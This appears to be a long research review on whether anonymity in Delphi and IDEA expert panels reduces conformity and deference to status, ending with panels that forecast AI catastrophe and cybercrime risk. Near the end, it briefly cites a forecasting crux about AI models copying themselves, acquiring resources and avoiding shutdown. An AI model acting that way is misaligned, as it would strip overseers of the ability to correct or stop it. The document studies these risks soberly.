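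Participants in real Delphi surveys say that both reflection and other people's answers lead them to change their own. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) sorted 2,298 reasons that people in three health-care surveys gave for changing a score. Having had time to reflect was the most common, with 482 mentions. "Vicarious thinking", or considering the matter from someone else's position, was second with 424, of which people attributed 291 to seeing other participants' scores. These figures may understate conformity, since a person who changed an answer to fit in might prefer to say that they had reflected, or might believe that they had.

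### Confidence and seniority

Rowe and Wright's results supported what the Delphi literature calls the theory of errors, the idea that a panel improves when its least accurate members revise the most. For this to happen in anonymous rounds, panelists need some sense of when they are likely to be wrong, which their confidence may provide. In a 2011 study of Delphi forecasts of Australian rules football, Bolger, Stranieri, Wright and Yearwood found that panelists were more likely to change a forecast if they had low confidence in it or were in the minority.

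Gürçay and her colleagues turned the idea into a formula. They asked each student how many others in the group would do worse on the question, and predicted the second estimate like this:

second estimate = (c/n) × first estimate + ((n − c)/n) × group median

Here n is the size of the group and c is the number of people the student expects to beat. Suppose a student in a group of ten estimates 60 and the median is 20. The formula predicts a second estimate of 32 if the student expects to beat three people, and 52 if the student expects to beat eight. On this model, people who think they know more than the rest have more influence on the group's final answers, even when they are anonymous.

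Gürçay and her colleagues cite research suggesting that the link between confidence and accuracy is weak. In the experiment by Girard and colleagues, students who began with a right answer were right about 90% of the time on later attempts. By the tenth attempt, those who had first said they were not sure were right about half the time, and those who had begun with a wrong answer were right about a quarter of the time. Girard and colleagues conclude that people who admit ignorance learn the most. That may be true, but half of the unsure students would also have been right by luck if they had all eventually guessed between the two remaining options. The students who stayed wrong are the bigger concern for a panel, because anonymity does nothing to make such people doubt themselves.

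Nobody seems to have tested directly whether senior panelists revise less than junior ones. The closest evidence is from Carpenter and colleagues, who found no significant effect of age. With each additional ten years of age, clinicians' ratings shifted about 0.02 points less in favour of treatment. But this measures whether older clinicians became more or less favourable to a treatment, not whether they stuck more closely to their first ratings. Most participants were also within a few years of 46, and age is only a rough guide to rank.

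Profession had a clearer effect. Between rounds, mental health professionals lowered their ratings of one talking therapy by about 0.2 points, while general practitioners' ratings of it hardly changed.

The question is worth testing because a stubborn panelist can keep some influence without being named. Suppose the chief scientist on a panel never changes their estimate and the others all move toward the group's mean. Because that mean includes the chief scientist's estimate, the final mean will be closer to it than the first one was, even though the others can't see whose estimate it is and so can't defer to the chief scientist by name.

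### Panels assembled in advance

In a real group, the feedback depends on who takes part, so researchers can't easily vary one feature of it at a time. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2020), in *The Simulated Group Response Paradigm*, proposed preparing the feedback beforehand. Researchers first collect answers and rationales from one set of people, or write them themselves. Each new participant then answers a question, sees a selection of the prepared answers, and answers again. For the participant this is just like a two-round Delphi, but the researcher controls which answers appear to come from the rest of the panel.

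Simulated panels also need far fewer people, because each participant counts as a separate observation. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) calculate that comparing real panels of five and nine would take 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. With simulated panels, it would take 120 people, plus perhaps 60 more to supply the answers.

They used the method to study panel size. Thirty people supplied answers and rationales for ten short-term yes-or-no forecasting questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Another 252 people, recruited online, each gave an answer, a rationale and a confidence level between 50% and 100%. Each then saw 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 of the prepared answers, as if on a panel of 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19. In every condition, two-thirds of these answers contradicted the participant's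 own. The answers on each side of a question came with versions of a single rationale in half of the conditions, and with three different rationales in the other half.

Participants rarely changed their answers, revising only slightly more than one in ten even in the conditions with the most revision. The chance of a change followed a U shape, falling as panels grew from 7 to 10 members and rising again in panels of 13 to 19. Bolger and his co-authors had expected the opposite curve. They speculate, without having tested it, that people weigh the arguments in a small panel, become overloaded in a somewhat larger one, and follow the majority when there are too many answers to read. In the larger panels, participants mostly saw the same arguments repeated, so any extra influence there came from how many people made them and not from new information.

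The researchers scored each participant's improvement over the ten questions by adding 1 for every forecast changed from wrong to right and subtracting 1 for every forecast changed from right to wrong. Neither panel size nor the variety of rationales affected this score. Initial confidence, which averaged about 77%, did not predict who would change an answer, unlike in the football study. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their answers more often.

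The low rate of change is partly a result of the yes-or-no format. A participant whose confidence in "yes" fell sharply, from 80% to 55%, did not count as having changed their answer. On a panel that gives probabilities, the same drop would have shifted the group's estimate.

The lack of improvement is also less discouraging because the prepared majority disagreed with participants whether they were right or wrong, so it contained no information about the truth. In a real panel whose majority is usually right, outvoted panelists are usually wrong, and following the majority helps them. In this experiment, most participants were right at first on eight of the ten questions. If 70% start out right and everybody is equally likely to switch, more than twice as many changes will be for the worse as for the better. Bolger and colleagues found about as many good changes as bad ones, so people with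 wrong answers must have been more willing to switch than people with right ones, as the theory of errors predicts.

Bolger and colleagues list several practical questions about Delphi that laboratory evidence has not answered, including whether panelists should see one another's status. Their method would make the missing experiment on names much cheaper to run, since a researcher could attach names or job titles to some of the prepared answers.

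### When dissenters leave

A panel can also converge without anybody changing an answer. Suppose the panelist who estimated 30% in the drug example drops out before the second round, and the others repeat their answers of 1, 2, 5 and 10%. The range falls from 29 points to 9, a bigger drop than when all five moved 40% of the way toward the median. The median estimate also falls, from 5% to 3.5%. A reader who sees only the summary of each round would think the panelists had revised their answers toward agreement.

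*Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a review of studies in medicine, warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, so the final round can overstate agreement. Anonymity may make leaving easier, since no colleague will notice. Delphi facilitators often ask only the panelists with extreme answers to explain their reasoning, and those panelists can avoid this extra work by moving toward the middle or by leaving.

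Dropout varies a great deal. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes clinical trials should measure, cites one small panel that lost nobody and another that lost 2 of its 12 members. It mentions causes such as holidays and long questionnaires. *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs* reports that only 38 of the 74 people who answered the first round completed the second. It found no significant difference between the first-round ratings of those who stayed and those who left. This is only mildly reassuring because, with so few people and a strict threshold for significance, the two groups' averages would have had to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to count as significantly different.

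Comparing the average ratings of panelists who left and those who stayed can fail to show that dissenters dropped out. If some dissenters rate an item much higher than the panel and others much lower, their average can be the same as everyone else's. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* plotted each person's average first-round score by whether that person returned, and this check has the same weakness. A facilitator should instead compare how far panelists in each group were from the median on each question, which is possible only if each person's answers can be linked across rounds.

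Nasa and colleagues say that Delphi reports seldom describe dropout clearly. The simplest remedy is to calculate convergence only among people who answered both rounds. This prevents dropout from being mistaken for persuasion, but it does not recover the dissenters' views. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* describes a plan to invite everyone to the second round, including people who missed the first. A facilitator can also keep a missing panelist's last estimate in the final calculation and report the result with and without it. Adding rounds is unlikely to help. RAND's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) noted that answers converge mostly between the first and second rounds. Later rounds may therefore lose more dissenters than they persuade.

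### What the feedback contains

The facilitator's choice of feedback largely determines whom panelists follow in an anonymous round. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues demonstrated this in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (2016), which used three Delphi surveys about cancer surgery and breast reconstruction. Patients and health professionals rated how essential it was to measure certain outcomes or to tell patients about them. For the second round, the researchers randomly chose half of the participants to see only their own group's ratings, while the other half saw the patients' and the professionals' ratings separately.

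Half the panelists saw only their own group's ratings, and half saw both groups' ratings. The two halves changed about the same share of their ratings, by about the same amount, but in different directions. Patients and professionals who saw only their own group's ratings agreed on whether to keep 65 to 82% of the items, depending on the survey. Those who saw both groups' ratings agreed on 74 to 94%. The ratings had no right answers, so the trials can't show which result was better. But they weaken the concern, based on the SIDE model, that telling an anonymous panel what another group thinks will make each group cling to its own norm. Patients and surgeons may be a favourable case, though, because they want the same operation to succeed.

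Highlighting the most popular items had little effect on ratings in a later trial. Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, asked clinicians which data an obesity surgery registry should record. All saw median ratings before the second round, and about half also saw a list of the five most popular items in each section. The share of people who rated those items as critical rose by 3.2 percentage points with the list and 2.3 without it. More than 95% of participants already supported some of the items, so there was little room for a larger effect. Only 45% of the first-round participants answered the second round, leaving 123 people in the comparison.

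Relevant facts seem to improve panelists' answers more than extra statistics do. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) gave people a median and quartiles for 20 general-knowledge questions, then tested two additions to this feedback. Adding a relevant fact made the answers more accurate and led people to change more of them, while adding individual percentiles did not improve accuracy. Unlike a median, a fact can move the whole panel in one direction, including the person in the middle.

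Reasons can have a similar effect, but the evidence on them is mixed. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a summary of research on the method, describes an experiment like Rowe and Wright's in which participants who saw reasons without averages were less likely to change their forecasts than those who saw averages or nothing, but their accuracy improved the most. In the football study, better rationales accompanied better forecasts, but reading rationales still moved panelists toward the majority. People who know more about football probably write better rationales, but readers may not be able to tell which rationales are good. Readers can also count the rationales for each forecast and follow the majority, even if most of those rationales give much the same reason.

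A facilitator who wants panelists to judge the arguments on their merits could therefore merge duplicates and show each argument once, without saying how many people made it. But panelists would then lose the count, which is useful evidence when the majority is right and its members reached their answers independently. As a compromise, the facilitator could collect a second estimate after panelists read the arguments and a third after they see how many people made each one. The facilitator could then see how much each panelist moved in response to the majority alone, and use the second estimates if that movement looked like herding.

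## Field tests of the IDEA protocol

In field tests of the IDEA protocol, panelists could question one another's arguments directly before giving a second, unattributed answer in private. Second estimates were usually more accurate than first ones, and discussion did not make panelists' answers much more alike. Researchers also found that an expert's standing among colleagues is a poor guide to accuracy, which supports one premise of the argument for hiding names. But no test had a comparison group that put names on its second estimates, so the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from anonymity.

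### Four years of geopolitical forecasts

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, began a four-year tournament in which five research teams forecast political, economic and military events. One team included groups that used IDEA. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analysed the forecasts of the 150 people in these groups who answered at least one question in both rounds. The participants ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts and worked remotely in groups of about ten. Together they answered 155 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013.

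About three quarters of the Brier scores and about two thirds of the calibration scores improved in the second round. Most participants also gave narrower ranges after the discussion. In Seaver's experiment, by contrast, interaction made groups less well calibrated. Hanea and colleagues plot each person's average Brier score before and after discussion but don't report an overall average for either round, so their results show that most people improved but not by how much on average.

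In the first year, the team ran four groups in Australia and three in the United States. *The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, 2012) reports that, among participants who revised their answers that year, second-round forecasts had Brier scores 23% better than first-round ones. Because the Brier score squares errors, the typical error fell by about 12%. The gain across all participants must have been smaller, since some did not revise.

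Individual scores can also improve without the group's estimate improving. Suppose two panelists give an event probabilities of 20% and 60%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the mean of their estimates, 40%, scores 0.36. If both then move to 40%, the average of their individual scores improves to 0.36, but the group's estimate stays at 40%. For someone using the group's answer, the accuracy of the average matters more than the number of panelists who improved. An earlier paper by the same team, *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, reports that group accuracy improved too.

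The groups also did well against other methods. In the first year, the Australian groups' Brier scores were 51% better than those of a simple average of analysts' forecasts, and the American groups' were 10% better. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the groups answered different questions. The team's own prediction market beat the simple average by 47%. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, another paper from the project, also reports good results against both the simple average and the prediction market, though some differences were not statistically significant. These comparisons, like those between Delphi and meetings, are limited because the methods differed in much more than anonymity.

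Hanea and colleagues found that people who posted more comments and shared more links had better Brier scores, and took this as evidence that discussion is valuable. The evidence is weak because conscientious people may both post more and forecast better. Comparing how much active and inactive members improved between rounds would be more informative.

### Whether discussion made panelists less independent

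Averaging works best when panelists make different mistakes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Critics of discussion worry that it leads everyone to the same mistake. For n panelists whose errors are of similar size and correlate with one another at r, a standard formula gives the expected squared error of their average:

squared error of the average = squared error of one panelist × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

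If ten panelists' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the squared error of their average is 37% of a single panelist's. At a correlation of 0.4, it is 46%. If discussion raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4, it would therefore have to cut each panelist's squared error by about a fifth to keep the average as accurate as before.

To measure lost independence, Hanea and her co-authors calculated the average correlation between the estimates of people in the same group, conditional on the outcomes. Without that condition, the estimates of two good forecasters would correlate strongly even if neither had influenced the other, because both would give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Conditioning on the outcomes removes this source of agreement and leaves the tendency to be too high or too low on the same questions.

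*Classical meets modern* calls the loss of independence "relatively modest" and says better group accuracy made up for it. In their later paper, Hanea and colleagues describe the pattern of dependence as "effectively the same" before and after discussion.

This is fairly good evidence against heavy herding. Suppose the answers of ten panelists correlate at 0.3, and everyone then moves 30% of the way toward the group's mean, about as far as Carpenter's clinicians moved toward their median. The correlation would rise to about 0.49, which an analyst would probably notice. However, an average over many questions can obscure a few questions on which a group followed one confident member. The correlation would also have stayed the same if most people had ignored the discussion.

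A higher correlation would not necessarily have made the group's estimate less accurate. In the example of ten panelists, the group's mean does not change, because each person's error shrinks as their answers become more alike. Correlation reduces accuracy if panelists move toward something less accurate than their own average, such as a mistaken colleague's estimate.

Much of the dependence between panelists probably comes from information they share, such as news reports, rather than from discussion, so hiding names would not remove it. Wintle and colleagues noticed that different groups gave very similar average forecasts, even when those forecasts were wrong, and suggested that the groups had drawn on similar information.

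### The Great Barrier Reef and a military aircraft

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on quantities rather than probabilities. Their Great Barrier Reef exercise asked 14 questions about the future, on topics including starfish density, coral bleaching, water temperature and the commercial catch of coral trout. Of the 76 people who answered the first round, 58 completed the second, in eight groups of five to nine. The researchers could score 13 of the questions, but not the one about stranded turtles, because the agency that counted the turtles changed its methods.

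Because the questions used different units, the team rescaled each answer so that 0 was the lowest best guess anyone had given and 1 was the highest. The error on a question was then:

error = | log₁₀ ((truth + 1) / (estimate + 1)) |

A perfect estimate scores 0 and the worst possible estimate scores about 0.3. If the truth is at the bottom of the scale, an error of 0.031 means the estimate was too high by about 7% of the range of answers.

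| Measure (median) | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Error of individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of groups | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of true values inside groups' 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less so. The groups' ranges captured one more true value out of 13, without becoming wider on average. The median individual changed only three best guesses, and about two thirds of individuals' changes brought them closer to the truth. For groups, the share was only 52%. The groups' errors could still fall because some corrections were very large, such as the change from 60 starfish to 0.6.

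The researchers also averaged the answers of all 58 people as if they were a single panel. This panel's error fell only from 0.030 to 0.029, and its ranges contained 69% of the true values in both rounds. So discussion seems to have helped small groups mainly by removing individual mistakes, which matter less in a large panel. It did little to correct errors that most participants shared.

Hemming and colleagues found little sign of groupthink. Participants mostly stuck to their first answers, as Bolger and Wright's review would predict. Adding the first-round answers of the 18 people who dropped out made the groups slightly less accurate. Those people had done no worse than the others in the first round, but they had missed the chance to correct their mistakes.

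*Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, describes a later application at the Australian Department of Defence. Experts estimated how many aircraft of a planned type the country would lose to causes such as bad weather or inexperienced crews. They answered by email, met for a two-day workshop and then revised their answers in private. The organisers added 15 questions with checkable answers, 13 of them about past events. The average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. Discussion and revision improved calibration, as did averaging the experts' answers.

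### Whether high-status experts are more accurate

The argument for hiding names depends on status being a poor guide to who is right. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 experts in fields such as public health, biosecurity and ecology. Participants briefly described their training and experience to one another. Each then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer factual questions about the workshop's topic. An expert's status was the average rating from colleagues. The experts then answered five to ten questions, discussed the answers and answered again in private.

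The table shows how closely status went with error. A negative correlation means that higher-status experts were more accurate.

| Workshop | Experts compared | Correlation, first round | Correlation, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
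| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, but the workshops were too small to show that it is no guide at all. With 20 experts, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Most of the correlations are negative, and their average, weighted by the number of experts, is about −0.18 in both rounds, just short of significance. If status and accuracy both follow bell curves, a correlation of that size means the higher-status of two experts is the more accurate one about 56% of the time. The true link may be somewhat stronger, since five to ten questions give only a rough measure of an expert's accuracy.

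Experts' ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.85 overall). Burgman and colleagues did not compare self-ratings with accuracy, but the reef team did and found no significant relationship in any of five subject areas. Years of experience predicted accuracy no better. Past accuracy seems a more promising predictor. From the third year of the forecasting tournament, the organisers put the previous year's best forecasters in one group without telling them. That group outperformed the others each year, though the difference was not statistically significant.

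These results suggest that a panel loses little by hiding general status. A panelist who always sided with the more eminent of two colleagues would pick the more accurate one only slightly more often than by chance. But the ratings measured general status, so they don't show how much a panel loses by hiding more specific information, such as who collected the relevant data.

Organisers who want to hide participants' status also have to avoid revealing it at the start. At two of the workshops, most participants did not know one another, but after each had spent about a minute introducing themselves, the ratings they received from others closely matched their self-ratings. The introductions that Jiang and colleagues recommend for live IDEA workshops could establish a similar ranking before anyone has seen an estimate.

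A name alone can also be a status cue because it usually reveals gender. When the reef team asked participants to recommend experts, they named 85 men and 37 women. Hemming and colleagues had no data on the proportion of men in the field, so the imbalance may reflect who works in it. Women's 80% ranges contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's, and women's best guesses were slightly more accurate. Panelists who gave more weight to men's answers would therefore have favored the more overconfident estimates.

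In the frog ecology workshop, several of the most experienced participants improved substantially after discussion, which is why the correlation there changed from 0.19 to −0.47. This is some evidence against the idea that senior experts are too stubborn to learn from others, but with 13 participants it is little more than an anecdote.

### What panelists can work out about one another

How much panelists knew about one another varied between the tests. In the tournament's first year, the groups talked over a shared email list. Wintle and colleagues say these groups were not anonymous, because the team wanted more direct discussion. From the second year, participants used a website where they could choose a username that nobody would recognise, but they could also reveal their education or background.

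The reef participants had code names, and the facilitator circulated their comments, but some comments revealed estimates. One participant expected more starfish than the previous count of 0.05 per tow, but no more than ten times as many, which implies an estimate of at most about 0.5. After checking where Rib Reef was, another wrote that they would lower their best guess to 4. Readers could infer that this participant's first answer had been higher than 4 and look for it on the chart. They also knew the likely second answer before the participant submitted it.

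Panelists who announce their second-round answers in advance partly defeat the purpose of keeping that round private. They could still enter something else without anyone noticing, but people often feel bound by what they have said in front of others. A facilitator could ask panelists to discuss the evidence without saying what they plan to answer.

Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that some people may stay silent in a face-to-face discussion to avoid revealing which estimate is theirs. They argue that a strictly anonymous second estimate largely solves the problems of dominance and conformity. But a panelist who believes a famous colleague must be right can follow that colleague just as easily in an anonymous estimate.

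### Why the improvement can't be credited to anonymity

By the time panelists make a second estimate, they have seen the group's answers, discussed them and had a chance to think again. Rowe and Wright found that forecasts can improve when people simply answer again. Neither the tournament nor the reef exercise had a control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, as both teams admit. Wintle and colleagues compared their 23% improvement with a gain of 4 percentage points that Herzog and Hertwig had found from averaging two judgments by the same person. They thought the difference suggested a benefit from discussion. But the 23% covers only people who chose to revise, and replacing an answer is different from averaging two, so the comparison cannot replace a control group.

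The passage of time is another possible explanation. Forecasts generally get easier as the deadline approaches, and news can arrive between rounds. Reports of coral bleaching on the Great Barrier Reef first appeared toward the end of the first round and were almost daily by the end of the discussion. Participants generally raised their estimates of how many reefs would show bleaching, and they might have done so without hearing from one another.

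At two of Burgman's workshops, half the participants saw the others' estimates but did not discuss them before answering again. Comparing the two halves could help separate the effect of discussion from that of feedback, but the researchers report only that excluding the participants who had no discussion made no important difference to their overall results.

The tests also differed in how much participants could see of one another during the discussion:

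| Test | Contact during the discussion | Change after the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Burgman and colleagues, six workshops | Mostly face to face, after introductions | Average accuracy improved at all six |
| Wintle and colleagues, first year of the tournament | Shared email list, not anonymous | Brier scores 23% better among people who revised |
| Hemming and colleagues, reef | Written comments passed on by the facilitator | Median group error fell from 0.031 to 0.027 |
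| Hemming and colleagues, defence | Two-day workshop | Calibration improved |

Estimates improved whether or not participants knew who was talking, so anonymous discussion does not seem to be necessary for improvement. The table can't show whether anonymity makes the improvement larger, because the tests used different questions, participants and measures. It also can't show what the private second estimate contributes, because every test used one. To find that out, an organiser would have to have all groups hold the same kind of discussion, then ask a random half of the groups to submit their second estimates under their names.

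The participants may also have had little reason to defer to one another. Hanea and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their findings would hold in groups whose members seek status or guard information. Burgman's workshops may contain some evidence on deference, since the team recorded each expert's status and both sets of estimates. An analyst could check whether junior experts moved toward senior experts more than senior experts moved toward them. If the junior experts did move more, even though nobody else could trace their second estimates to them, private answers alone would not be enough to prevent deference to status.

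## How panels on AI catastrophe have used anonymity

Several research teams have collected experts' estimates of catastrophic risks from AI over multiple rounds. None compared named with unnamed feedback, so their results can't show how anonymity affected the estimates. They do show what organisers have hidden and, in some cases, how far participants changed their answers. In the studies that recorded these changes, opposing groups' estimates stayed far apart even after months of argument.

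### A Delphi on 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. The panel had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The questions covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to weapons. Panelists estimated the severity only of risks they said they had expertise in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

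For each risk, panelists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Panelists answered once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

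| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was still at least 5% for all of them. A large enough financial loss counts as a catastrophe, so these are not probabilities of human extinction. They also can't be added up to give an overall risk, because one disaster could count under several headings. An AI system helping someone to make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both of the first two.

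The figures are means, not medians. Saeri and colleagues note that their panelists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a mean of 21.5% may not be close to a typical panelist's estimate. The choice between mean and median also affects how much conformity could change the result. If eight panelists say 5% and two lower their answers from 90% to 40% to fit in, the mean drops from 22% to 12%, while the median stays at 5%.

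### What the 272 panelists could see

Answers were unattributed throughout. Before revising them, panelists saw other people's anonymous comments and histograms of the previous round's ratings. A language model summarised the comments, and panelists could open the full list below the summary. In the summary on AI systems that pursue their own goals, for example, panelists read that "multiple experts" doubted that pragmatic measures would be enough. Panelists could thus learn the majority view from both the histogram and the summary.

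In some of the comments that Saeri and colleagues published, panelists disagreed with that majority. One was surprised that more people did not see arts and recreation as highly exposed to toxic content. Another thought that other panelists had overlooked how often users deliberately provoke a chatbot into producing it. Supporters of anonymity hope for this kind of frankness. But the researchers selected the excerpts, partly for clarity, and the panelists might have written the same things under their own names.

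Unsigned comments can still contain status cues. One panelist cited their own research on AI fairness and safety to support a high estimate of harm from discrimination, much as students separated by partitions in Boje and Murnighan's study mentioned their astronomy courses. Hiding authors can also cause confusion when software writes part of the feedback. One panelist singled out two comments by "other experts", but the second reads like a line from a computer-written summary. If it was, the panelist mistook a program's description of the group for a colleague's opinion.

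Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved between rounds. Their data are public, so other researchers could work this out if the files link each panelist's answers across rounds. To save time, the survey software filled in panelists' earlier answers in later rounds, so an unchanged rating might mean that a panelist had read the feedback and was unconvinced, or that they had clicked past the question. The supplement gives examples of feedback on severity only from the third round, so panelists may have had just one chance to revise their probabilities of catastrophe.

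The paper nevertheless credits the Delphi method with reducing conformity and status effects. Its source is *Research guidelines for the Delphi survey technique* (Hasson, Keeney and McKenna, 2000), a guide to running such studies, not an experiment on anonymity. The claim about status is plausible because panelists could not tell which comments came from famous colleagues. The claim about conformity is weaker because people in anonymous groups often follow the majority, and this panel could see what the majority thought.

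After the study, many panelists let themselves be identified as participants, but their answers stayed anonymous. The paper has 188 authors, many of whom were panelists, and thanks another 54 people by name. Other panelists chose to remain anonymous. The published comments carry neither names nor codes. Panelists can therefore publicly vouch for the study without having to defend a particular number.

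### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants had reason to persuade one another. At least 80 experts took part, along with about 100 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests on short-term geopolitical questions. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explains its design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

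Participants first made forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made its last changes. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage and argued on an online platform.

Karger describes who could read whose forecasts in these stages but doesn't say whether comments carried real names, so the tournament can't be clearly classed as anonymous or identified. Even if teammates used usernames, it would have been less anonymous than Saeri's Delphi, because they exchanged comments for months and the usernames would have worked like Sylvester's colour labels.

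Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the organisers paid the winners. This encouraged people to explain themselves well, but it also gave them a financial reason to seek their teammates' approval. Hiding names would not remove that reason, because teammates could still vote for a username. A panel that wants to limit normative influence would do better to have outside judges award the prizes.

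The groups' forecasts of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 changed as follows:

| | Private first forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. On this question, all of the narrowing came from the experts lowering their forecast. The superforecasters also lowered theirs slightly.

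The drop in the experts' figure has several possible explanations. The experts may have deferred to people with better forecasting records, or the superforecasters may have had better arguments. Karger points out that growing public attention to AI safety during the tournament may have reassured some experts, and doesn't put much weight on the statistical significance of the change. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' figure could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

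The persistent gap between experts and superforecasters is also only weak evidence that status had little influence. Experts who were unmoved by superforecasters might still have followed a respected expert on their own team. That would have narrowed the spread of the experts' forecasts in the second stage, before they met any superforecasters, but it might not have changed the gap between the two groups. An analyst looking for deference in the tournament's records should therefore start with individual forecasts within each team.

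The tournament also does not show which group was closer to the truth about extinction. Its organisers now know the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these and their estimates of existential risk.

### Sceptics and worried experts

In spring 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The "concerned" side put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the "sceptics" put it at 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

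The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it, far more than Delphi panelists usually spend. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would soon be answered and whose answers would change their minds. According to Karger, the two sides largely understood each other's arguments by the end but converged very little. Both sides expected even the best crux to close only about one percentage point of the gap by 2030.

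One such crux was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this. If it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the other side's estimate.

The sides agreed on more than is apparent from their headline numbers. Sceptics saw a 90% chance, and concerned participants an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and concerned participants at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, and a collapse in population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous. People can disagree about timing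 without anyone being intimidated, so hiding names might not have brought the sides closer together.

The organisers did, however, sort participants into two opposing sides, which may have made them less willing to change their forecasts. A sceptic might have been reluctant to raise an estimate in front of other sceptics, in which case a private final forecast would have made that easier. Or the labels might have led participants to think of themselves mainly as members of their side, in which case the SIDE model predicts that hiding individual identities would make them follow their side's view more closely. The organisers could have tested these explanations by letting a random half of each side submit final forecasts that their own side would never see.

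The patients and surgeons in Brookes and colleagues' trials did not stick to their own group's view in this way, but they had not joined as opponents.

### Panels on AI and cybercrime

In 2025, Murray et al. and Barrett et al. each asked experts narrower questions about how AI could help criminals attack computers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes both studies as two-round elicitations.

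Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to estimate an attacker's chance of developing malware with the help of an AI model, assuming a 25% chance without AI. Each expert looked at a hacking exercise and made the estimate as if that exercise were the hardest one the model could solve. The team repeated this with five exercises of increasing difficulty, so that anyone who knows how a new model performs on such exercises can look up a rough estimate of the risk. Barrett and colleagues asked experts for a series of estimates about a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

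A panel can run two rounds without being anonymous, as IDEA shows. Both cybercrime teams published individual experts' estimates and written reasons, which is more than most Delphi studies do. If the published estimates include both rounds, other researchers could check whether experts moved toward the group's average and whether those with unusual answers moved most. To check for deference to senior colleagues, they would also need to know who was senior and whether the other experts could tell.

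Lorenz and Fritz used these studies to test a Delphi panel of AI models. They assigned a different expert persona to each of five copies of a model, and another copy acted as facilitator and wrote the unattributed feedback.

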